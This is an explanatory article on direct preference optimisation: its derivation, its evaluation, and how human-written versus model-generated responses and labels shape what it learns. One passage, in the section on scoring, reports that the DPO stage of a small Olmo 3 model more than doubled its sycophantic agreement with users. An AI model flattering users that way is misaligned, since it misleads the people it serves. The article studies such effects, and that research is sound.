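# Direct preference optimisation on mixed human-written and model-generated data

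## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers then relied on to turn raw language models into useful assistants. RLHF needs a second model to score responses and needs the model in training to keep writing new ones. Standard DPO needs neither and trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the contents of that set matter a great deal.

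Preference datasets often mix responses written by people with responses generated by models, perhaps including an earlier copy of the model being trained. The judgments of which response is better may also come from people or models. The DPO formula has no term for who wrote or judged a response, and each response enters the calculation only through the probability of its text. Authorship can therefore affect the result only through the wording of the responses and which ones are labelled as preferred.

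### Imitation, comparison and reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response $y$ gives the model's probability for that response given the prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call this probability distribution over responses the policy. The products are tiny, so calculations use their logarithms. A log-probability of −40 means the model has about a four in a billion billion chance of producing exactly that response.

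Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they take prompts with good example responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those responses, so that the model learns to imitate them. Good examples are expensive, but people can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write either. SFT datasets also contain only answers to imitate, with no way to mark an answer as one to avoid.

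A preference pair supplies both kinds of information. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Learning from such verdicts requires some assumption about how they arise, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their scores:

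$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

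RLHF with a reward model puts these pieces together. After SFT, developers sample pairs of responses from the SFT model and ask people to choose between them. They then fit a reward model, a network that outputs one score per response, so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the observed choices as high a probability as possible. In the last phase the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the language model towards high-scoring text. The quantity to maximise is

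$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour text that the reference model finds improbable. The setting beta ($\beta$) fixes the price of such drift.

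Without that penalty, the policy can start producing text that the reward model scores unreliably. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, known as reward over-optimisation, in which the policy overfits to the reward model's errors and its score stops tracking real quality.

### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

The objective above has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. Fix a prompt and divide the objective by $-\beta$. Maximising the original then amounts to minimising

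$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

Define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. A smaller beta gives the reward more weight and lets the best policy move further from the reference model.

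Taken forwards, the solution is of little practical use, because nobody can sum over every possible response to find $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to one prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the term that nobody can compute cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human verdict in terms of two language models. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and choose the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Each response now has a score that depends only on the two models:

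$$s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the implicit reward of the response. It plays the part of the reward model's score, though no separate reward model exists. The difference in brackets is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, or log-ratio for short. The margin $m$ of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss is an average over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

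$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = s(y_c) - s(y_r)$$

The loss falls as the margin grows.

The substitution loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry assumption is less secure, because real verdicts may come from several judges with different tastes, and a single score per response may not explain them all. Developers can still minimise the loss in that case, but the resulting policy depends on which texts appear more often as chosen than as rejected.

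### One pair, worked through

Suppose beta is 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and training has changed the log-probabilities of one pair as follows.

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −35 | −38 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, so the loss on this pair is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.693.

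The policy now gives both responses the same probability, yet the pair already counts as correctly ordered, because the loss depends on changes from the reference model, not on which response is more probable. The chosen response does not need to become more probable either. If the policy had ended with a log-probability of −42 for both, the chosen response would have fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 7, and the margin would again be 0.5.

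The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, shows how much each pair counts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the margin. A step of training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a force proportional to the weight $\sigma(-m)$. Every pair starts at a weight of 0.5. In the example the weight has dropped to σ(−0.5), about 0.378. At a margin of 3 it is below 0.05, and the pair hardly matters any more, while at a margin of −3 it exceeds 0.95.

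This weighting keeps training stable. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an unlikelihood baseline, which raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the other's without this weighting, and on summarisation it produced strings of a single repeated word. But the weighting doesn't distinguish hard pairs from mislabelled ones. If someone marked the worse response as better and the rest of the data train the model to prefer the other, the margin turns negative and the mislabelled pair gets more weight.

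Beta multiplies the whole gradient and also scales the difference between the two log-ratios to give the margin. To reach a margin of 0.5, the log-ratios must differ by 5 when beta is 0.1, but by only 1 when beta is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation. Later work stays in a similar range. For example, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tries values from 0.01 to 0.3 for standard DPO.

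Standard DPO sums log-ratios over the tokens in a response, while a length-normalised version divides each sum by the number of tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training recipe for open models, uses the length-normalised version, the only variant its developers tried that improved on their starting checkpoint overall. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares standard DPO with the length-normalised version for the OLMo 2 model, which uses a beta of 5. This beta does not keep the model extremely close to the reference model, because dividing by length makes it equivalent to a standard beta of 0.1 for two responses of 50 tokens each, or 0.01 for two responses of 500 tokens each. Betas from different studies are therefore comparable only when the studies use the same version of the loss.

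### Where the responses come from

Standard DPO computes its gradient from only two responses per prompt, both taken from the dataset. In PPO, the policy generates new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them, so a good response can be rewarded even if it isn't in the dataset. Standard DPO doesn't generate responses during training, which is why Morimura and colleagues compare it to supervised learning.

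*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that a step of DPO leaves the probability of a high-quality response unchanged if that response lies outside the distribution from which the pairs come. Taken literally, this is too strong. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so raising some must lower others. A neural network also uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on one polite refusal will make similar refusals more likely. The theorem holds better as a claim about the training signal. DPO receives no direct evidence about responses missing from the pairs, so any change in their probabilities is a side effect.

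The distinction between on-policy and off-policy responses, which comes from reinforcement learning, is therefore important. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained or a recent copy of it. Off-policy responses come from any other source, such as a different model or a much older version of the same one. Human-written responses are always off-policy, regardless of their quality.

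The original DPO experiments used both on-policy and off-policy pairs. For a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings from their own SFT model and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, so the pairs were on-policy at the start of training. For dialogue, they used about 170,000 conversations released by the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses from an undisclosed language model, with the one a human preferred marked. These pairs were off-policy, and the model that produced them was not available as a reference, so the researchers first fine-tuned their own reference model on the preferred responses to make it assign such text a reasonable probability.

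On-policy data also becomes less on-policy during training, because each update moves the policy away from the model that wrote the pairs. Offline training fixes the dataset in advance despite this, while online training generates new pairs as it proceeds. Whether data starts out on-policy does not depend on whether training is online, though the two distinctions are easily confused. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained a web-research agent offline on about 21,000 initially on-policy pairs, which its own SFT model had produced and another model had scored.

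The self-play method in *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. One model writes both responses, but it is given a helpful hint when it writes the chosen one. DPO then trains it to give the hinted answer without the hint. The model wrote the chosen response itself, but might rarely have produced it from the prompt alone.

### How experimenters score the result

A falling loss shows that the policy fits the pairs, but not that its answers have improved. Research on mixed data repeatedly uses four measures to check for improvement.

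The gold reward score comes from a reward model used in place of human judges. Morimura and colleagues trained small reward models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, for use during training, and used a larger public one, built by the OpenAssistant project, to score the results. They shifted the larger model's scores so that the SFT model averaged zero. Using separate models guards against rewarding a policy that has merely learnt the quirks of the reward model it was trained with. This does not protect against quirks in the gold model. If that model scores confident phrasing higher than people would, confident phrasing will be counted as quality. The units of the score also have no meaning outside that model.

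A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on the baseline, does not measure how large the difference is, and reflects the judge's preferences. Rafailov and colleagues relied mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge. It chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent of the time. They then checked GPT-4 against human judges, who preferred DPO to PPO in 58 per cent of direct comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO in 54 per cent when the instructions asked for a concise summary and 47 per cent when they did not, so adding that request changed which method won. The result changed because GPT-4, without the request, favoured longer and more repetitive text than people do. On individual cases, however, GPT-4 with the prompt asking for concision agreed with people about as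 often as people agreed with each other (67 and 65 per cent).

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a standard set of instructions on which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Its length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate of what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long. This removes the judge's length bias but not its other biases, such as a preference for certain formatting. The benchmark also covers only part of what a model can do. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that when they updated the models that wrote and judged their preference pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 35.2 to 47.5, while the average over nine benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, fell from 55.5 to 55.4. AlpacaEval also doesn't detect some faults at all. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*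 (2026) found that the DPO stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model more than doubled how often it sycophantically agreed with users. Over the same stage, its length-controlled win rate rose from 21.8 to 43.3.

The usual measure of harmlessness is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. A classifier normally decides which answers are harmful, so its mistakes affect the score, and the score covers only the attacks included in the test. Because a model could get a perfect score of zero by refusing every request, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, also test for excessive refusal. They warn that their absolute scores are not directly comparable with published leaderboards where their judge differs from the one a benchmark prescribes, as it may for AlpacaEval.

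### Where developers use DPO in late 2026

DPO remains a regular stage in the training of openly documented models, usually alongside reinforcement learning rather than in place of it. The Allen Institute for AI trains Olmo 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, the same order used for its predecessor in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Ettinger and colleagues use DPO to improve ability as well as to adjust style. Further imitation of a stronger model's reasoning made their reasoning model worse, but pairing that same text with answers from a much weaker model improved it. Apertus 1.5, which Swiss public institutions released in October 2026, puts DPO after reinforcement learning. DPO raised the average on the developers' benchmark suite from 49.3 to 54.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3 to 61.2 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter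 model, which was released directly after that stage. The smaller model trained on online pairs, the larger on a mixture of offline and online pairs. DPO has also spread beyond chat to research agents such as OffSeeker and to video generation, where *TeleBoost* (2026) makes it the last of three stages. It is harder to establish how far the leading commercial laboratories still use DPO since, as Xu and colleagues note, even the strongest models with public weights are typically released without their data or training recipes.

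## Who wrote the responses and who judged them

The provenance of a preference pair is the record of who or what wrote its prompt, wrote each response and assigned the label. Each of these parts can come from a person or a model, independently of the others, so "human data" is ambiguous. It can mean human-written text or human-labelled text, which a person only judged and a model often wrote.

Published datasets don't always record who wrote each response. A tutorial from Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, lists four fields in the preference dataset orca_dpo_pairs, none of which identifies an author: a system instruction, a question, a chosen response and a rejected response.

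Who wrote the prompts matters because DPO gets direct evidence only about the kinds of request in the dataset. For Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), crowdworkers chatted with a model and either asked for help or tried to provoke a harmful reply. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. The workers had no definition of harm, and their attempts to provoke it ranged from prompts about violent crime to asking what the model would write in alphabet soup. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part of the dataset, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness part. The choice of prompts had therefore linked some groups of people to harmful requests before anyone judged a response. Many HH prompts are also only partly human-written, because each prompt includes the whole conversation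 so far, with the model's earlier replies.

### Pooled pairs and cross-source pairs

Two datasets can contain the same amount of human writing and still give DPO very different evidence. For example, two datasets might each have 100 prompts with two responses per prompt, for a total of 100 human-written and 100 model-generated responses. In the first, a human writer composed both responses to 50 of the prompts, and a model generated both responses to the other 50. In the second, every prompt has one response from the writer and one from the model.

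The dataset with 50 prompts for each author combines same-source pairs, in which both responses come from the same author or model, so authorship can't explain the label. The other dataset consists of cross-source pairs. If the judges prefer the human response in 80 of the 100 pairs, any habit that distinguishes the writer from the model, such as shorter sentences or fewer headings, predicts the label 80 per cent of the time, even if the habit has nothing to do with quality.

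Answers from two strangers are technically a cross-source pair too, but they carry less risk of this kind. With thousands of writers, no one person's answers are chosen often enough for DPO to learn that person's habits. The risk grows when answers from one source, or one type of source, are regularly chosen.

### What the datasets contain

The table classifies eight collections of preference data by the authors of their prompts, responses and labels.

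| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Who is compared with whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Crowdworkers, in conversation with a model | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | One model with itself, or two models |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers, plus some model text | Volunteers' rankings | Mostly people with people |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit votes and posting times | People with people |
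| TL;DR summaries | Reddit users | Reddit users and OpenAI's models | Hired labellers | Person with model 44%, one model with itself 41%, two models 15% |
| UltraFeedback | Existing instruction collections | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4's scores | Models with other models |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety questions, varied by augmentation | Alpaca models of three sizes | Human annotators | Models with models |
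| orca_dpo_pairs | Existing instruction collections | GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model | A fixed rule | Strong model with weak model |
| Llama 3 preference data | Annotators | Meta's models, with some responses edited by annotators | Annotators | Two models, or an edited response with the original |

Only two of these collections consist mainly of human-written responses. Stanford's Human Preferences dataset has 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. Its developers inferred a preference whenever a later comment had a higher score than an earlier one, since earlier comments have longer to gather votes. They did not ask anyone to compare the comments directly. The posts all date from before 2023, so very little of the text is likely to come from ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022.

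*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, a volunteer project in which more than 13,500 people wrote prompts, played the part of the assistant and ranked one another's replies. The project then merged the rankings with a voting method. Of its 161,443 messages, 8,576 (about 5 per cent) are openly synthetic. A few very active contributors supplied a large share of the rest, so individual writers' habits may influence the data more than the number of contributors suggests.

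The TL;DR dataset has many pairs of both kinds. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took Reddit posts that came with a short summary by the poster, called a TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). They paired these summaries with summaries from OpenAI's models, and also paired model summaries with each other. The comparisons behind their final reward models add up to 64,709. In 28,242 of these, labellers compared a human-written summary with a model's. In another 26,831, both summaries came from the same model with the same sampling method, and in the remaining 9,636 the model or the sampling method differed. Stiennon and colleagues did not plan these proportions but chose which models to sample by what seemed best at the time.

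HH has no human-written responses to speak of. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed crowdworkers two responses at each turn, from one model or from two, and asked them to pick one. The data has three parts:

- The base part has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The responses come from a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it had just read a series of model conversations.
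- The rejection-sampling part has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. Here the model typically wrote 16 responses, and a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) selected the best.
- The online part has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none for harmlessness. It includes responses from models that Anthropic was improving with reinforcement learning and replacing about once a week.

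About 95 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons come from the base part, but only 37 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons do. As a result, when a policy is trained on all of HH, the better responses from the later models are almost all answers to people who wanted help.

In UltraFeedback, models wrote the responses and a model judged them. Wang, Chen and colleagues report in *More is Less* (2025) that the four responses to each prompt come from four of 17 models. According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GPT-4 scored each response for instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The widely used binarised version takes the response with the highest overall score as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. Responses from stronger models should therefore tend to be chosen more often, though GPT-4 still judges each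 response on its text.

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's answer is always the chosen one in orca_dpo_pairs and the LLaMA model's answer is always rejected. Nobody judges individual pairs, so the label only indicates which model wrote the answer, and any pair in which the weaker model gave the better answer is mislabelled.

Editing makes it harder to say who wrote a response. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta describes asking annotators to improve the response they had preferred, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one at the top. An edited response and its original may differ by only a few words, so they share most of their style. Comparing them isolates what the annotator thought needed fixing, which is not possible with an ordinary pair of a human-written and a model-generated answer.

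### When "human" refers only to the judge

Two studies of DPO on mixed data use HH or similar sets to represent human responses. Morimura and colleagues wanted to simulate a project that can afford only a few good human-written responses. They treated the original HH responses as the high-quality 25 per cent of the data and generated the other 75 per cent with their own SFT model. A gold reward model labelled the generated pairs.

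The original responses in this experiment were also model text. Morimura and colleagues trained on 43,835 helpfulness and 42,537 harmlessness examples, which matches the size of HH's base part, so the "human" responses almost certainly came from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. The 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model had learnt to imitate the chosen HH responses. The experiment therefore mixed a large model's writing with a small model's imitation of it. This is still a fair test of filtering when response quality varies, but it doesn't show what happens when people write a quarter of the data.

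Wang and colleagues have a similar problem with wording. One of their training conditions pairs "human-chosen" responses with responses from the model being trained. For safety, the human-chosen responses come from PKU-SafeRLHF, where Alpaca models wrote them. For general ability, they come from UltraFeedback, where models wrote the responses and GPT-4 chose among them, so no human wrote or chose them. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety better from their own outputs than from examples by stronger models or humans. Their experiments are relevant to the claim about stronger models, but none of them, including the additional experiments on HH, has a human-written condition.

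The facts about HH are public, and Stanford calls the HH responses "machine-written" in the description of its own dataset. But the confusion limits what these experiments can establish. A result on HH can show that human judgments help in choosing between model responses. Evidence about human writing has to come from datasets such as OpenAssistant, Stanford Human Preferences or the part of TL;DR that compares human-written summaries with model-generated ones.

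The difference can also affect a trained judge. Bai and colleagues' preference model chose correctly in 86 per cent of a separate set of comparisons. Its worst error was on an entirely human-written example about US presidential elections, where it strongly favoured a fluent answer with factual mistakes over one that admitted to not knowing. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because it had trained only on model-generated text. That is plausible, but they also found that crowdworkers rarely checked facts and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A preference model could have learnt from those labels to reward confident mistakes, whoever wrote them.

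Human authorship does not guarantee quality either. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose the assistant's side of conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses about 57 per cent of the time, though the paper warns against treating this as a measure of performance on real tasks. On TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own in 61 per cent of cases. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, in 43 per cent. Whether the human response tends to be chosen or rejected therefore depends on the model it is compared with, so DPO would usually train towards the human summaries on a dataset built with the imitation model and away from them on one built with the model trained on human feedback.

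### How reliable the labels are

People often disagree about which response is better. In the TL;DR training data, two labellers agreed on 72 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. If every comparison had one correct answer and labellers made independent mistakes at the same rate $e$, they would agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Setting this to 0.72 gives an error rate of about 17 per cent. If researchers make mistakes at the same rate, the same simple model predicts that the majority verdict of three labellers would agree with a researcher 78 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77 per cent. This suggests that much of the disagreement behaves like random error, although differences in taste could produce similar figures. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

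The kind of pair also affects how reliable the labels are. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time when comparing two varied samples from one reinforcement-learning policy, and about 80 per cent of the time when comparing a varied sample from an imitation-trained model with the human-written summary. Cross-source pairs can thus have more reliable labels than same-source pairs, most likely because the gap in quality is wider. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which judges agree could unintentionally shift the dataset towards cross-source pairs.

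Agreement was lower for HH, where Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on about 63 per cent of some 320 comparisons. If both groups were equally reliable, each had an error rate of about 25 per cent. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unusually hard. They had selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than the accuracy of their labels. When Anthropic reviewed the workers, the roughly 20 most prolific had supplied about 80 per cent of the data, so the labels largely reflect the preferences of a small group.

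Reddit votes are not independent opinions, because users can see a comment's score before they vote and a high score attracts more votes. Stanford's developers acknowledge this herding effect. When one comment in a pair has a large lead, the lead may partly reflect an early advantage.

A correct label can also mark a bad response as chosen. For the harmlessness part of HH, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, and the other became the chosen response. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these chosen conversations, a random tenth. Only 11.8 per cent were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5 per cent, the model was harmless only because it failed, for example by producing nonsense, repeating the question or misunderstanding it. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful and were chosen only because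 the alternative was worse. Each conversation had only one reader, a member of the team, so the exact shares are uncertain, but even a large error would leave acceptable responses in the minority. More careful labelling could not fix this, because many of the pairs contained no good response.

### Model text in human-written data

Text that a project commissions from people may now come from a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that workers had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed, and applied it to 46 new summaries. It marked 21 (46 per cent) as synthetic, or 15 (33 per cent) when the threshold was a predicted probability above 98 per cent.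 The sample is small, and each figure has a margin of error of 12 to 15 percentage points. Keystroke records support the classifier, however. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human under the stricter threshold.

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task a month later with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and estimated that about a third had used a model. They then tested countermeasures on 720 workers. With no restrictions, the estimated rate of model use was 27.6 per cent. Telling workers not to use a model and showing them the abstract as an image, which they could not copy, lowered it to 15.9 per cent. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose speed or pasted text showed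 they had used a model admitted it.

The synthetic summaries in this experiment were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40 against 31 per cent). A quality filter could therefore favour undisclosed model-generated text. Excluding such text also had a drawback, because summaries that the classifier marked as human kept fewer keywords when the instructions expressly forbade using models.

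These estimates come from the summer of 2023 and from a task unusually well suited to chatbots, so they don't give a contamination rate for any preference dataset. The date of collection is a better guide to the risk. OpenAI collected the TL;DR comparisons by 2020 and Anthropic published the HH paper in April 2022, both before ChatGPT. OpenAssistant's 2023 release is at greater risk, and Kilcher and colleagues concede that some volunteers may have automated their entries despite efforts to stop copied answers. Labels could also be affected, because a worker can ask a chatbot which of two responses is better. Neither crowd-work experiment measured this, and it would be harder to detect than a synthetic summary because a label has no prose for a classifier to examine.

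## What DPO learns when chosen and rejected responses come from different sources

If people wrote most of the chosen responses in a preference dataset and a model wrote most of the rejected ones, DPO learns to prefer human phrasing along with whatever made the human answers better. Pan and colleagues derived a formula that shows how strong this effect can be. It gives the policy with the lowest possible DPO loss for any distributions of chosen and rejected responses, even if the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently.

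### The policy that minimises the loss

For a given prompt, let $\pi_c(y)$ be the probability that the chosen response is $y$, and $\pi_r(y)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. With independent draws, a pair in which $a$ beats $b$ has probability $\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)$, and a pair in which $b$ beats $a$ has probability $\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)$. Among all pairs that contain both, the share in which $a$ is the chosen response is therefore

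$$\frac{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)}{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)+\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}\right)$$

The DPO estimate of this share is $\sigma(s(a)-s(b))$, where $s$ is the implicit reward, and the loss is smallest when the estimate is right for every two responses. The implicit reward must then equal $\log(\pi_c(y)/\pi_r(y))$, plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. It is also, by definition, beta times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Solving for the policy gives

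$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its sum over all responses.

DPO raises a response's probability relative to others if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, for whatever reason. It treats correct arithmetic and opening with a compliment equally if they distinguish chosen from rejected responses equally well.

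The independence assumption fits some datasets closely. In orca_dpo_pairs, GPT-4 always supplies the chosen response and a LLaMA model the rejected one, and the two models answer each prompt separately. The ideal implicit reward is then the log of the ratio between the text's probability under GPT-4 and its probability under the LLaMA model. The same ratio gives the best possible statistical test of which of two sources produced a sample, so DPO on this dataset amounts to learning to tell GPT-4's responses from the LLaMA model's.

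The assumption fails when a judge compares the two responses, and the formula can then overstate how much the odds change. Suppose every pair contains the same two answers, $a$ and $b$, and the judge picks $a$ 80 per cent of the time. Then $a$ makes up 80 per cent of the chosen column and 20 per cent of the rejected column, so with a beta of 1 the formula multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by 16. The true optimum multiplies them by 4, because the judge picks $a$ four times as often as $b$. The exact result depends on which responses are paired as well as on what each column contains.

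### A good answer suppressed for its style

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a good one in a human style (H), a good one in the model's style (M) and a bad one in the model's style (B). The table applies the formula to two datasets, with a beta of 1. In the first, people wrote 90 per cent of the chosen answers and 2 per cent of the rejected ones. In the second, they wrote 10 per cent of the chosen answers and 10 per cent of the rejected ones.

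| Answer | Reference model | First dataset: chosen / rejected | Policy after DPO | Second dataset: chosen / rejected | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (good, human style) | 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.02 | 0.955 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.024 |
| M (good, model style) | 0.55 | 0.08 / 0.49 | 0.038 | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.921 |
| B (bad, model style) | 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.49 | 0.007 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.055 |

For the first dataset, H gets 0.05 × 0.90/0.02 = 2.25, M gets 0.55 × 0.08/0.49 ≈ 0.090 and B gets 0.40 × 0.02/0.49 ≈ 0.016. Dividing each by their sum, 2.356, gives the probabilities in the table. M is a good answer, but its probability falls from 55 per cent to under 4 per cent. The policy has still learnt that M is better than B, since M's share of the probability on model-style answers rises from 58 to 85 per cent. However, the preference for human style leaves little probability for either.

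In the second dataset authorship no longer predicts the label, and M rises to 92 per cent. H falls even though it is as good as M, because it is the only human-style answer in the example, and giving human answers equal shares of the chosen and rejected columns means H is chosen as often as it is rejected. If the data also contained a bad human answer, and H made up 8 per cent of the chosen column and 2 per cent of the rejected one, H's chosen-to-rejected ratio would be 4 and M's 3.5. Equal shares therefore give human answers a fair chance only if those answers vary in quality and the judges tell the good from the bad.

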